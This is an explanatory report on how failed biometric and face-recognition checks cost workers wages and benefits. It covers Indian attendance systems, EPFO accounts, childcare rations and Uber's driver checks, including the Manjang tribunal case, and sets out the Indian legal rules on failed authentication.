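A much larger dispute in Mumbai probably had little to do with unreadable fingerprints. In April 2019 the corporation deducted pay from almost 70,000 employees, and 20,000 of them received nothing, according to HRKatha (2019), a trade publication for personnel managers. Some of those affected were senior officers, who do not do manual work. Most said they had been away on election duty and that the attendance department had failed to record it. Others complained of faults in the biometric system and of approved leave that was never entered in it.

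Chandigarh's municipal commissioner treated missing scans as disobedience. HRKatha's *Mark biometric attendance or lose salary* (2020) reports that the commissioner withheld the February 2020 salaries of almost 300 of the city's 1,800 employees because they had not marked biometric attendance, and told them to give a valid reason. An employee whose fingers didn't scan could presumably have given that as her reason, but she would still have gone unpaid while officials considered it.

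Cities have since moved to face recognition, and the disputes have continued. Hyderabad's sanitation workers reported unexplained pay cuts of 1,000 to 5,000 rupees in August 2024, after the city replaced its fingerprint machines, according to The Hindu's *In new attendance system, absence from work costs their weekly off*. As the headline indicates, a worker marked absent also lost her paid day off, so a failed match that nobody corrected would cost her two days' pay. A real absence would cost her the same amount, so the rule could explain some of the cuts without any recognition failure.

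Bhopal switched to face recognition on 16 October 2025. Three weeks later, more than 1,000 daily-wage workers protested that the city had paid them for only 15 days, according to Free Press Journal's *Bhopal News* (2025). If the pay was for October, those 15 days match the part of the month before the new system started, which would mean the system had recorded none of their work. A union leader, Anil Shravan, said most sanitation workers didn't own a smartphone. A worker without a phone can't attempt a match, so the problem may have been mainly a shortage of devices and training. The unions complained to the municipal commissioner and threatened to strike.

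### A face scan to open a retirement account

Workers in formal jobs in India save for retirement through the Employees' Provident Fund Organisation (EPFO), which collects contributions from them and their employers. Each member needs a Universal Account Number (UAN), which stays the same when she changes jobs. Employers used to generate these numbers for new staff. On 30 July 2025 the EPFO announced that from 1 August almost every new member would have to pass an Aadhaar face check in the government phone app UMANG.

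TaxGuru (2025) reproduces the orders and the user manual. The worker enters her Aadhaar and mobile numbers, types in a code that arrives on the phone linked to her Aadhaar record, and then scans her face. If it matches, the app creates her UAN. Employers can still generate numbers in exceptional cases such as international workers and citizens of Nepal and Bhutan, but the order does not mention Indian workers whose faces don't match. The manual's advice for them is "Retry or contact support". (The manual closes with what looks like a chatbot's offer to turn the text into a PDF, so nobody seems to have proofread it very carefully.)

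The old process had problems too. The Ministry of Labour and Employment said in April 2025 that it had repeatedly reminded employers to have their staff activate their numbers. In the new process, the worker's details come straight from her Aadhaar record, so she no longer relies on her employer to enter them correctly or set up online access. This helps workers whose employers are careless or slow.

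Employers objected within weeks. The Association of Industries and Institutions, which has more than 7,000 members, asked the ministry to keep the employers' website open alongside the app and to allow a grace period of six to twelve months, according to Outlook Money's *Industry Body Raises Concern Over EPFO’s Aadhaar-Based Face Authentication Mandate*. The association also proposed that employers generate numbers in bulk and leave the face check until later.

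The Indian Staffing Federation, which represents about 1.8 million contract workers, gave more specific reasons. Many of these workers had no mobile number linked to Aadhaar, and differences in phones and cameras could make the face check fail, as People Matters' *EPFO’s new facial authentication rule for UAN* (2025) reports. A worker with no linked number cannot reach the face scan, because the code comes first.

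The federation also warned that staffing firms hire in bulk and that a delay in issuing UANs would hold up both hiring and retirement contributions, according to The Economic Times' *ISF flag issues with new registration of workers* (2025). It asked for a six-month postponement. Its members had a financial interest in the postponement, since they would have to help each new worker through the app, and the federation complained about the cost. Both groups' letters are good evidence of where the process could break down, but neither group reported how many workers had failed.

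The government kept the rule. By July 2026 members could no longer generate or activate a UAN on the EPFO website, according to IANS's *EPFO restores upgraded member portal, shifts UAN services to UMANG app* (2026). The face check also applies to a drive to enrol workers whom employers had left out of the fund. KPMG's *Flash Alert 2026-199* (2026) lists it as mandatory for each worker an employer declares. An employer can therefore make up a labourer's missed contributions through the drive only after she passes the check.

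This check happens once, unlike a worksite check. Failing it can hold up a job offer or months of savings, but doesn't remove a day from the wage record. A worker who moves between short contracts may have left before anyone fixes the problem.

### Food rations at childcare centres

India's village childcare centres, known as anganwadis, hand out food twice a month for pregnant women, new mothers and young children to eat at home. Since 1 July 2025 the Ministry of Women and Child Development has required staff to match a recipient's face before giving her the food. The staff who run this check are low-paid workers themselves, and it adds to their work.

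BOOM's *When a face scan decides who eats and who keeps their job* describes a childcare worker, Meena, trying to get the app to accept a woman named Avni. Meena told Avni to keep her face straight, blink once and perhaps pull her scarf over her head, as in her stored photograph. The scarf may well help, since it would then hide the same parts of her face in both pictures. But Meena had to guess what would work, and other families may have been waiting. If a centre serves 40 people and each check takes three minutes including retries, the checks take four hours a month.

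In March 2025, before the rule took effect, M. Shanmugam, a member of the upper house of Parliament, passed on complaints about the check in Rajya Sabha's *Need to review the facial recognition system for issuing Take Home Ration* (2025). The ministry issued its order on 30 May, according to The News Minute's *Facial recognition on Poshan app*. When the rule took effect, childcare workers told Down To Earth about technical faults, missed rations and pressure from officials (*Mandatory facial recognition for women’s nutrition scheme sparks fears of exclusion*, 2025). The West Bengal government also opposed the process, but a union leader told NewsClick that it was going ahead there anyway.

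The government argues that the app prevents theft and saves work. The Press Information Bureau said in July 2026 that childcare workers had previously kept 11 paper registers and could not authenticate recipients. It said that Aadhaar checks eliminate invented names and that face recognition confirms the food reached the right person. Replacing the registers could save more time than the face checks take, though nobody seems to have measured either.

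Official figures show low take-up. The ministry reported that by December 2025, 27.9 million of 47.3 million children, or 52.68%, had received rations under the new system, according to Deccan Herald's *2.79 crore Anganwadi kids avail benefits of take home ration scheme*. These figures are inconsistent, because 27.9 million is 59% of 47.3 million, and 52.68% would be 24.9 million. Either way, around 20 million children had not received rations through the system.

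This shortfall is not a failure rate for face matching, partly because about 23% of recipients in August had not completed the identity check that comes first, according to I-CONnect's *Automating Exclusion*. By December the ministry counted 45.1 million children with completed paperwork, which leaves at least 17 million who had completed it but not received food through the system. Their faces may have failed to match, but the food may also have arrived late, the family may have been away, or staff may have handed it over without using the app. BOOM's *AI facial recognition is denying food to pregnant women across India* attributes thousands of refusals to failed authentication, far fewer than the shortfall.

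Failures are even harder to see in another official category. In September 2025 the app's public dashboard listed 5 million women and children as having "opted out" of supplementary food, Scroll.in reported. The dashboard does not separate people who may have refused the food from those whom staff may have been unable to register.

### Drivers locked out by a selfie

Uber introduced selfie checks for drivers in India in 2017, to stop people from working on someone else's account. The app asks for a photograph, sometimes several times a day, and compares it with the one on file. For *Uber’s Facial Recognition Is Locking Indian Drivers Out of Their Accounts* (2022), MIT Technology Review surveyed 150 of the country's roughly 600,000 Uber drivers. Almost half said they had lost access temporarily or permanently because of a problem with a selfie.

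Adnan Taqi, a driver in Mumbai, took a selfie at dusk and lost 48 hours of work. Days later another selfie locked him out for a week, and he suspected that his longer hair and stubble were the cause. Santosh Kumar, in Hyderabad, said he pulled over under a streetlight whenever the app asked for a photograph at night. These drivers face similar problems to workers at a pond, except that they hold the camera themselves and can look for better light.

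Uber told the magazine that it never deactivated anyone on the basis of face recognition alone. It said that at least two people checked each rejected photograph, usually within 25 seconds, and that the software could handle changes in hair. It also disputed an anecdote about one driver, which the magazine then removed. The survey can't be used to settle the disagreement, because drivers know only what they learn from the app and the helpline, and a sample of 150 gives a national rate only if the magazine chose the drivers at random. But if Uber is right about its process, then either human reviewers also rejected Taqi's dusk photograph or Uber locked the account for another reason and didn't make that clear.

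A driver named Srikanth faced the same confusion in 2021. More than a month after losing access, Srikanth told reporters that an Uber employee had said, "your selfie is wrong. I cannot do anything". The employee had referred the matter to a technical team, which never contacted Srikanth. An Uber spokesperson said Srikanth had actually lost access for breaching the company's community guidelines, according to Jacksonville Free Press.

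### The case of Pa Edrissa Manjang

The best-documented dispute comes from Britain, where Pa Edrissa Manjang, a black man of African descent, began delivering food for Uber Eats in Oxfordshire in November 2019. On the evening of 30 April 2021 he received an email permanently suspending him for sharing his account. Less than three hours later, he received a message saying he had failed a face check. He replied that the algorithm was racist and repeatedly asked for a human to look at his photographs. Uber answered the next morning that its decision stood because of "continued mismatches".

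Manjang brought a claim for indirect race discrimination, harassment and victimisation. He argued that face recognition makes more mistakes with people from ethnic minorities, and that he had lost his work as a result. According to the Employment Tribunal's *Mr P E Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd Others* (2022), Uber's defence was that the software had never rejected him.

According to Uber, couriers could choose whether software or people checked each selfie. If the software rejected one, it went to three human reviewers, and the courier failed if at least two of them saw no match. Manjang completed 43 checks between September 2020 and April 2021. He chose the software for 36 and passed every time. He chose human reviewers for the other seven, and on 1 December 2020 they wrongly decided that a selfie wasn't him. In late April, Uber's systems flagged four login attempts whose times and places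 suggested that more than one person was using the account. Uber said this triggered the suspension.

Uber restored Manjang's account on 16 September 2021, after four and a half months, but forgot to tell him. Its staff had tried to re-examine the December selfie, but the company had made it unavailable for privacy reasons. They lifted the suspension because they could not confirm the failure. When they later recovered the picture, they found that it was dark and probably did show Manjang.

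If this account is correct, a person made the mistake, which complicates the usual advice to have a person make the final decision. A reviewer who sees only a dark photograph is missing the same detail as the software, but one who could ask for another picture or phone the courier would have had more information.

Uber's rules at the time also made occasional errors a risk for couriers who did many checks. A second failure at any time after the first led to deactivation unless the courier appealed successfully. If a courier has a 1% chance of wrongly failing each check and failures are independent, the chance of at least two failures is about 7% over 43 checks and about 15% over a full year at the same pace.

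Manjang's lawyers disputed Uber's log, saying that when a selfie failed, the app sometimes asked for another and the log omitted the first. Uber's witness replied that these were checks that had not worked, rather than failures that could lead to deactivation. That distinction is fair when deciding whom to suspend, but the missing attempts mean that 36 passes out of 36 may overstate how accurately the system recognises people.

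In July 2022 the judge refused to dismiss the claim. The log was "only one piece of the puzzle", and Uber had produced no documents showing the unusual logins. Uber had also conceded that it gave Manjang the wrong reasons at the time. After a second hearing, the Employment Tribunal removed one allegation on a point of law and otherwise confirmed the 2022 decision (*Mr P A Edrissa Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd Others*, 2023). A 17-day trial was due in November 2024.

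The two sides settled in March 2024, and Manjang received a payment. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which had helped to fund the claim, calls this a win in *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog*. BBC News' *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case* opens by describing the checks as "racially discriminatory", in quotation marks, but the tribunal never found that they were. As the law firm BCLP's *UK HR Two Minute Monthly* (2024) points out, the settlement left the question of bias in the software untested. It also left open whether Uber's explanation was true and whether Manjang was legally an employee. The commission's account still attributes his removal to a failed recognition check and an automated process, which Uber had denied.

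### Who can correct the error?

In most of these cases, the person a rejected worker can reach cannot correct the mistake. Uber's support agents couldn't see the face-check records, so they sent Manjang standard replies, and they never passed his complaint to the team that could have reviewed it. A labour contractor can no longer create a UAN for a new worker. Meena could rearrange Avni's scarf, but she could not override the app. A mate in the rural job scheme is in a similar position when NMMS rejects a face, unless an exception applies.

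Uber's design was better in one respect than the public systems described here. It called for people to compare the two photographs whenever the software found no match, and it let British couriers avoid the software altogether. The EPFO's manual offers only another try or a helpline. But Uber's reviewers did not help Manjang once his complaint had gone to the wrong team. His lawyer argued that Uber restored the account after seeing publicity about the planned claim. Uber said it had already restored the account and the press reports only drew its attention to that fact.

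Workers can confront a public employer together more easily than they can an app company. Bhopal's sanitation workers shared an employer, a payday and a commissioner, and more than 1,000 of them protested together three weeks after the system began. Drivers and couriers work alone and may not know that anyone else has been rejected. Manjang needed a union, a regulator and a legal team, and still spent two and a half years on a claim that never reached trial. A driver whom Uber rejects can try a competitor, although Ola and the delivery apps Swiggy and Zomato also ask for selfies. A worker whom the EPFO's app rejects has no other provident fund to join.

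Both private and public managers tended to suspect the worker first. Uber accused Manjang of sharing his account, and Chandigarh's commissioner assumed that 300 people had ignored an order. To answer such an accusation, a worker needs a record of each check that includes the date and time, the photograph, and whether software or a person made the decision. Uber produced its log of Manjang's 43 checks only after he had gone to a tribunal. Bhopal's sweepers would need similar records to show which days the new system had missed.

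## Who bears the cost of a failed match?

The worker bears most of the cost. Her loss over a year depends on how often the equipment fails to recognise her and how much each failure costs someone in her position, so the workers who go unrecognised most often do not always lose the most.

### Who fails more often?

The best evidence concerns age. Galbally and colleagues found that fingerprint quality declines from middle age onwards. But according to The Wire, UIDAI publishes no breakdown of authentication requests by age, so outsiders cannot calculate how much more often Aadhaar rejects a 60-year-old than a 30-year-old.

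The evidence is thinner for women. Their fingerprints scored lower than men's in the same study, and NIST found that many face recognition algorithms rejected women more often in police mugshots, but neither result comes from Indian labourers. The Tribune's opinion article *Aadhaar fails the women who need it most* reports that 36% of the women in its authors' own survey of 200 migrant workers in Delhi had had a biometric failure at a pregnancy-related hospital visit. The article attributes the failures to swelling, dehydration and medical complications. It doesn't give the number of women surveyed or compare them with men, so the 36% can't establish that women fail more often.

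Disabled people can fail biometric checks for reasons that cleaning or retrying won't fix. The Wire describes Sukra Oram, a woman in her eighties in Odisha who had lived by farm work and gathering forest produce. She could not straighten her fingers enough to put them on the scanner. Leprosy can bend or shorten the fingers, damage the eyes and stop the eyelids from closing, so one disease can cause a person to fail fingerprint, iris and blink tests. There seems to be no published failure rate for workers with leprosy, or for disabled workers in the job scheme generally.

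Migrants and people in places with poor signal have trouble with verification for reasons unrelated to their bodies. A migrant may miss the e-KYC drive because she is at a brick kiln when the officials come. She could face the problem again, since new job cards under the VB-G RAM G Act expire after three years and officials renew them only after verification. At a worksite without a signal, the check fails for everyone.

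### Who loses more from each failure?

When an outage stops 50 workers at once, all 50 can confirm it, and poor connectivity is an official ground for an exception. A woman will find it harder to make her case if the app rejects only her. People in areas with poor signal may therefore fail more often but find it easier to have a failure excused. They still lose time, like the workers in Raichur who waited five hours.

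People who live alone, or whose relatives also fail, have nobody else to rely on. Around 2018, People's Archive of Rural India interviewed a couple in Bengaluru, Kunnaiah Ram, 83, and Aadhilakshmi, 72, who had gone six months without rations because the machine recognised neither of them. The shop was two kilometres away, and Aadhilakshmi had recently had leg surgery. They depended on their son, a construction worker with three children, which she called a loss of dignity. A neighbour, a former construction worker, had received no rations for over a year. This testimony is about food rather than wages, and a few households can't show how common the problem was, but it does show the burden spreading to relatives who had passed every check. In Jharkhand, too, the 2017 survey found widows and older people among those who suffered most.

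Older and disabled people who can't travel also pay more to update their biometric records. The Wire reported that an update cost 100 rupees, while a home visit cost 700. Oram went without rations and her monthly pension of 1,200 rupees for the last 16 months of her life. If she missed every payment, she lost 19,200 rupees in pension alone.

Women may lose more because the alternatives often depend on someone else's phone or account. The Tribune cites a World Bank figure that 42% of women in rural India have no independent access to digital financial services. A woman whose one-time code goes to her husband's phone needs him nearby, but he may have migrated for work. For migrants, the main cost is travel. A worker who goes home to complete e-KYC pays the fare and loses her wages at the kiln.

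The new law recognises some of these differences. Single women, disabled people, people over 60, released bonded labourers, transgender people and members of particularly vulnerable tribal groups are entitled to a job card of a distinct colour. The law also entitles them to special protection in getting work, in having the work evaluated and in worksite facilities, but it does not list attendance. The app's October 2026 upgrade includes an alternative for older and disabled workers, but a single woman of 45 with worn hands and an old photograph would apparently have to rely on the general exceptions.

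### The price of one rejection

The immediate loss is a day's pay. The Gazette of India (2026) sets the daily rate from 1 July at 300 rupees in most states, including Bihar, Jharkhand, Rajasthan and Uttar Pradesh. Haryana has the highest rate of any whole state, at 409 rupees. For most workers, 300 rupees is a more realistic figure than the national average of 327.4 given in Vikaspedia's *State wise wage rate for unskilled manual workers*. That average is the unweighted mean of the 37 listed rates, so it gives three village councils in Sikkim the same weight as Uttar Pradesh.

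Workers can also lose income by making repeated trips to collect their wages. Tatta Lakshmi, a landless labourer in Andhra Pradesh, told People's Archive of Rural India in about 2018 that she had walked a kilometre and a half to the bank many times, only for the staff to tell her to come back the next day. For some of these visits she missed a day's farm work, which paid 150 to 200 rupees. About 16,000 rupees of her wages were outstanding because a computer operator had mixed up her records with another worker's, not because of her fingerprints. But a worker whose finger doesn't match makes the same kind of trip. Nookaraju, who worked on the scheme nearby, said the post office kept sending people away because of mismatches. He was waiting for 22,000 rupees, but this can't all be blamed on fingerprints, because a shortage of central funds was also delaying wages in the state.

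Suppose a worker in Jharkhand fails the face check on Monday. She digs all day anyway, hoping the mate will sort it out, but nobody does. On Tuesday, on a local official's advice, she travels to an Aadhaar centre to update her record. The Act's travel allowance is a rough guide to the cost of the journey. Workers sent to a site more than five kilometres from their village receive an extra 10% of the wage, or 30 rupees, for transport and living expenses.

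| Cost | Rupees |
|---|---|
| Monday's unrecorded wage | 300 |
| Tuesday's wage, lost to the trip | 300 |
| Travel | 30 |
| Biometric update | 100 |
| **Total** | **730** |
| Second trip, if she needs one (wage and travel) | 330 |
| **Total with a second trip** | **1,060** |

One failed match has cost her about 41% of a six-day week's pay, or 59% if she has to make a second trip. Khera and Moharil surveyed 288 people at correction centres in Delhi, and The Wire reported that 40% of those facing exclusion because of authentication errors had to visit more than once.

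The repair alone costs 430 rupees, so it is worthwhile only if it saves her at least two more days' wages, and she can't know whether it will. If NMMS still compares workers with the photograph taken at e-KYC, as LibTech India described, a new Aadhaar record may make no difference at the worksite. A worker who loses a single day's wages is often better off accepting the loss, which is one reason the number of complaints is a poor measure of how many failures occur.

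In principle, an unrecorded day shouldn't use up one of the household's 125 guaranteed days, so the worker could make up the lost wage by working another day later. This helps only households that would otherwise run out of days, and few do. She would also have to work two days for one day's pay.

The table leaves out payments to middlemen, for which there are no good figures. Nikhil Dey, a campaigner for workers' rights in Rajasthan, told The Wire that people paid bribes on top of the official fees for updates. The table also leaves out long waits. India's national auditor found about 48,000 cases pending with UIDAI at the end of March 2021, 7,020 of them for more than 30 days. Not all of these were biometric failures, but a worker who could not record attendance for 30 days would lose about 26 days' wages, or 7,800 rupees.

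Her dependence on her supervisor, the mate, is harder to measure in money. The mate decides whether to take another picture, move her into the shade or ask for an exception. Most mates may well help willingly. But one who wants a cut of her wages can easily threaten to withhold that help, and she will need it again the next morning. The Act requires officials to publish attendance every day, so a worker could find out that evening that she is missing from the record, if she or somebody she trusts can get online and read it.

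### Compensation for late wages, and for missing ones

The Act's formula for late wages is simple:

compensation = unpaid wages × 0.0005 × days of delay

A worker whose wages of 3,000 rupees, for ten days at 300 rupees a day, are late is owed 1.50 rupees in compensation for each day of delay, or 45 rupees for thirty days. The delay is counted only after the sixteenth day from when the muster roll closes, so in this case she receives her wages 46 days after it closes. If the state is also more than 15 days late with the 45 rupees, it owes her compensation on that sum too, at about two paise a day.

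The rate amounts to simple interest of 18.25% a year, which compares well with bank rates but less well with what a village lender might charge. At 3% a month, for example, borrowing 3,000 rupees for a month costs her 90 rupees, twice what the scheme pays her.

Another provision of the same Act entitles workers to their wages within a fortnight of doing the work. If a roll closes on Saturday, wages for the preceding Monday's work are due within 14 days of that Monday, but compensation starts only on the twenty-second day, so the wages can be a week late before any compensation is owed.

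A worker whose attendance nobody recorded gets no compensation for delayed wages, however long she waits. The Act requires a computer system to calculate compensation from the date the muster roll closed and the date the wages reached the worker's account. Her name may be on the roll, which lists everyone officials assigned to the work, but it shows no days worked. The scheme's records therefore show no wages due to her, so there is no amount on which to calculate the 0.05% compensation and no payment is recorded as late.

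The Act entitles workers to wages for each day they have worked, whether or not the app recognised them. But the wage calculation starts from the attendance record, which may omit days when recognition failed.

If she complains and officials accept two months later that she was there, her compensation for late payment could depend on which muster roll they use, which the Act doesn't specify. On the original roll, 300 rupees paid 60 days after closure would earn 44 days' compensation, or 6.60 rupees. On a new roll, the count of days would restart and she might get no compensation.

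The unemployment allowance doesn't cover the lost wages either. It pays at least a quarter of the wage, or 75 rupees a day, for the first 30 days, but the state no longer owes it once officials direct the applicant to report for work. A woman who is sent to a worksite, digs for a day and fails the biometric match can therefore end up with less than one who was offered no work.

A worker loses her full wage for a day that goes unrecorded, but if the wage is paid late, she is owed compensation of 0.05% a day. At that rate, the scheme would have to delay a daily wage of 300 rupees for 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, before the compensation equalled the wage lost on one unrecorded day.

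Even workers with recorded wages may not receive the compensation due under the formula. In Tatta Lakshmi's subdistrict, union activist Balu Gadi said that every worker was eligible for compensation and none had received it. Gadi quoted rates far higher than the formula's 0.05% a day. Under the formula, a full compensable year on Tatta Lakshmi's 16,000 rupees would have come to 2,920 rupees.

### Who decides and who pays?

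The parties that choose the equipment and the rules lose little or nothing when a worksite check wrongly rejects someone.

| Party | What it decides | What a wrongly rejected workday costs it |
|---|---|---|
| UIDAI | Matching software and threshold for Aadhaar checks | Nothing |
| Rural development ministry | How the attendance app works and when exceptions apply | Nothing; its share of the wage goes unspent |
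| State government | Staffing, training and the handling of complaints | Some staff time; its share of the wage also goes unspent |
| Local officials and mates | Whether to retry or use an exception | Time, and suspicion of fraud if they mark her present |
| App developers | How the software finds faces and tests for liveness | No known penalty |
| Makers of phones and readers | Quality of the camera or sensor | Perhaps a future sale |
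| Cash agents | How many fingers to try at a withdrawal | Nothing at the worksite; a commission when a withdrawal fails |
| Worker | Whether to try again, complain or give up | 300 rupees, plus any repair |

When a day's work worth 300 rupees goes unrecorded in a state that pays 40% of the scheme's costs, the central government keeps 180 rupees and the state keeps 120. They may later spend that money on somebody else's work, so they don't necessarily save it. But neither government's accounts show the error as a loss.

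For delays in payment, by contrast, the state must pay compensation upfront and recover it from whichever official or agency caused the delay. To make this recovery possible, the Act requires states to divide the payment process into stages, each with a time limit and someone responsible. Its list of stages runs from measuring the work to uploading the payment order, and so leaves out the attendance check, which comes earlier. Because the list is only illustrative, a state could add wrongly rejected attendance, but it is not required to.

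The central government specifies how biometric authentication works, but the states bear the cost of late wages and workers lose the wages that never arrive. Officials who act in good faith are also protected from lawsuits. That is reasonable for a mate (worksite supervisor) with a bad phone, but it removes one more way to make someone who could prevent an error bear its cost.

UIDAI similarly "takes no responsibility for deficient biometric capture" and leaves residents to update their own records, the national auditor wrote, according to The Wire. Of more than 30 million biometric updates in one year, 73% were officially voluntary, including updates by people whose authentication kept failing or whose prints an operator had captured badly. At 100 rupees each, those roughly 22 million updates would cost residents about 2.2 billion rupees. The auditor recommended that UIDAI review the charge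 because many of these people were not at fault, but UIDAI kept it.

This division of costs affects the choice of threshold. UIDAI sets the threshold for Aadhaar authentication, and the ministry and its technical partners presumably set it for matches against a reference photograph in NMMS. Suppose the thresholds of 50 and 60 from the earlier example, with the same error rates, are each applied to 10,000 genuine attempts and 100 by impostors, nobody retries, and each error costs a day's wage.

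| Threshold | Wages lost by genuine workers (rupees) | Wages paid to impostors (rupees) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60,000 | 300 |
| 60 | 180,000 | 30 |

Raising the threshold saves the scheme 270 rupees and costs workers 120,000. An official who looks only at the scheme's losses would still choose 60. The real figures will differ, and a lax threshold might attract more impostors. Ministers and UIDAI also face criticism in Parliament and the press when people go unpaid. But that pressure is weaker and comes later than the pressure from a loss in the budget, especially when nobody counts the rejected workers.

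The government can reply that fraud also hurts workers, and evidence supports this. When Andhra Pradesh's smartcards reduced theft, workers' earnings from the scheme rose by 24% without additional spending. The new law's limit on central funding strengthens the argument, because 300 rupees paid to an absent person may no longer be available to pay for someone else's day of work.

Fraud can also reduce public support for the scheme, although nobody seems to have measured this. Taxpayers who keep reading about fraud may reasonably wonder whether the money reaches the people who do the work. Jairam Ramesh, the opposition politician and former rural development minister who raised the cases of cloned attendance apps, described the fraud as plundering the rights of the poor, according to The Avenue Mail's *Congress slams BJP over MGNREGA attendance scam* (2026). The government makes much the same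 argument for its checks.

However, theft from a fixed budget leaves everyone in the area with slightly less work, while false rejections mean that the few people whom the software keeps failing to recognise lose many days of work. A stricter match also wouldn't stop the alleged fraud, since the cloned app reportedly used stored photographs.

Workers' interest in preventing fraud is a good reason to have checks, but not a reason to make wrongly rejected workers bear the cost of mistakes. If the scheme had to pay everyone it wrongly rejected, and could tell them from impostors, its total losses in the example would be 60,300 rupees at a threshold of 50 and 180,030 at 60, so the lower threshold would be cheaper for the government too.

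## What does the law require when a match fails?

Indian law gives a worker the right to be paid for every day she works, and several official documents state that an entitled person will not lose her benefit because a biometric check fails. But no published rule clearly requires the mate to mark a worker present when the phone does not recognise her face.

An Act of Parliament outranks the rules, regulations and notifications the government makes under it, and those outrank circulars, which are instructions to officials. The question-and-answer sheets the government published about the new job scheme are not law. A worker who wants to rely on any of these documents needs to know who must act, by when, what she can demand, and what happens if nobody acts.

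### Section 7 of the Aadhaar Act

Under section 7 of the Aadhaar Act of 2016, the government can make a publicly funded benefit conditional on a person undergoing authentication, proving that she has an Aadhaar number, or applying for one if she doesn't. The section also includes a proviso for "alternate and viable means of identification".

The proviso covers only people to whom UIDAI has not yet assigned a number, so a woman who enrolled ten years ago and whose fingerprint no longer matches can't use it. Her better argument is that the word "or" in the main clause makes proof of having a number enough, so she can show her Aadhaar card instead of passing the check. Officials could reply that section 7 lets the government choose which of the three to require.

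Parliament wrote a firmer rule for children in 2019. UIDAI's *Guidelines on use of Aadhaar under section 7 of the Aadhaar Act* (2019) state that, under this rule, nobody may deny a child a benefit because the child failed to authenticate. The Act has no equivalent rule for adults.

UIDAI's authentication regulations also require every body that sends it authentication requests, including the rural development ministry, to have a way to handle exceptions and a backup way to establish identity. The regulations set no deadline and don't specify what form the backup must take. A body that breaks the Act or the regulations risks a penalty of up to 10 million rupees, but only UIDAI can start a case.

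### The Supreme Court's 2018 judgment

The Supreme Court upheld section 7 by four votes to one in September 2018, in the Puttaswamy case. Justice A. K. Sikri, who wrote the main majority opinion, accepted that fingerprints change with age, accident, disease and disability, and that iris scans can fail too. He wrote that "no person rightfully entitled to the benefits shall be denied the same" on such grounds. He suggested that the regulations should provide other ways to prove identity, but did not order it.

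The majority declined to strike down the programme over exclusion, which it considered unproven. Sikri told the petitioners that the loopholes should be fixed and the system kept. He weighed a failure rate of 0.232% against the leakage and fake beneficiaries that he thought would return without Aadhaar. UIDAI had reported a much higher figure in its written answer to the same court, with 6% of fingerprint users failing, although the two figures probably measure different things.

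Justice D. Y. Chandrachud dissented and would have struck down the whole Act because the government had passed it as a money bill, a procedure that deprives the upper house of its veto. On exclusion, he held that no failure rate is acceptable when the benefit is as basic as food, and that "constitutional guarantees cannot be subject to the vicissitudes of technology". He cited the *Economic Survey*'s 49% failure rate for Jharkhand, which was a misreported share of grain. But his argument doesn't depend on a high rate, since it would apply to a single family wrongly refused food.

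Both opinions accept that an entitled person should get her benefit. The majority treats a denial after a failed match as a fault for officials to correct, while Chandrachud treats it as a reason not to make benefits depend on a match. The majority's view is reasonable if the exceptions work, but the court set up no way to find out whether they do.

The judgment also gives workers grounds to argue that wages fall outside section 7. The majority limited the section to welfare benefits for deprived groups and excluded money a person has earned, such as a government employee's pension. UIDAI's 2019 guidelines follow this reading, describing earnings as "a matter of right" and concluding that departments can't treat the pay of employees and contract staff as a section 7 benefit.

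A labourer who has dug a pond all day has earned her wage in the ordinary sense of the word. The government can argue that it is offering her a welfare guarantee of 125 days' work, and that it may check her identity before giving her the work. That is a fair answer to a worker who objects to e-KYC, but a much less convincing reason to withhold pay for work already done. The government could also rely on the job scheme's own Act, which separately requires biometric attendance. No court appears to have settled the point.

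### Later rulings

In January 2021, the Supreme Court dismissed petitions to review the judgment, again by four to one. Chandrachud dissented because he wanted to wait for a larger bench to decide the money bill question, which another bench had referred to it in 2019.

The most useful later ruling for people who fail camera checks is *Pragya Prasun v. Union of India*, from April 2025. Prasun, an acid attack survivor, tried to open a bank account but could not blink, as the bank's identity check required. The court held that access to digital services is part of the constitutional right to life, and issued 20 directions to make online identity checks accessible. Under one of them, the central bank must provide for ways other than blinking to show that a live person is in front of the camera. The case was about banks and similar services, but a job-scheme worker whose eyelids are damaged by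 leprosy could cite its reasoning.

In October 2025, the court allowed a government accounts office in Odisha to introduce biometric attendance even though the office had not consulted its staff. The ruling supports the government's case that it may use such systems, but it doesn't address what an employer owes someone the machine fails to recognise.

No court appears to have ruled on face-authenticated attendance in the job scheme or on the face checks for food at childcare centres. I-CONnect's February 2026 commentary calls for urgent constitutional scrutiny of the childcare centre checks, and relies on the court's older decisions on food and privacy.

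### From the 2017 circular to the 2026 notification

UIDAI issued its circular on exceptions on 24 October 2017, about a month after the death of Santoshi Kumari, a girl in Jharkhand whose family had lost its ration card. In December, Business Standard reported that her death had forced the government to devise other ways of delivering benefits. The government told Parliament that the circular provided for exceptions and for a backup way to establish identity (UIDAI, *Denial of Entitlement to Beneficiaries on Aadhaar Authentication*, 2018). The Hans India (2017) reported that any family member could authenticate to collect rations, but this does not help workers record their attendance.

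The Hans India also pointed out that the circular was hard to put into practice. In February 2017 the food ministry had issued a notification that made Aadhaar compulsory for rations. Because the notification was binding, a shop dealer had good reason to obey it rather than the circular.

On 19 December 2017 the Cabinet Secretariat, which coordinates the ministries, followed with a memorandum. Under it, departments "may" provide iris scanners as well as fingerprint readers where feasible. If the network is down, they may explore coupons with a QR code or one-time codes on a phone. Where online authentication isn't feasible, they may give the benefit to a person who has an Aadhaar number and record it in a register for later audit. A rejected worker needs this last option, but "not feasible" fits a network outage better than a false rejection on a working network.

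UIDAI has since told Parliament, without any such qualification, that "No resident can be denied benefits on the basis of Authentication failure". It added that the ministries that run the schemes would have any figures on denials.

The job scheme now has its own binding notification, which the Ministry of Rural Development (2026) issued under section 7 on 7 August, more than five weeks after face-authenticated attendance became the rule. It applies when face, fingerprint or iris authentication "fails due to any reason, such as poor quality of biometric information", which plainly covers a false non-match. The official must then offer another biometric or a one-time code, "wherever feasible and admissible".

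If neither is possible, the scheme "may" give the benefit on the basis of an Aadhaar card or letter with a secure QR code. An official scans the code with a phone, which confirms that the card is genuine by checking UIDAI's digital signature, without contacting UIDAI's database. Somebody can then compare the worker with her photograph by eye. A mate could do all of this at a worksite with no phone signal.

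The notification also orders the ministry to follow the December 2017 memorandum. This gives the memorandum more legal weight, but its wording still only permits departments to take the steps it lists.

Most of the notification's wording is generic. UIDAI's *Guidelines on publishing Gazette notification* (2025) provides a template for every kind of benefit, and lets ministries skip UIDAI's legal vetting only if they copy the template exactly. The paragraph on failed authentication comes directly from this template, which probably explains why the notification never mentions attendance, even though the job scheme depends on recording it daily.

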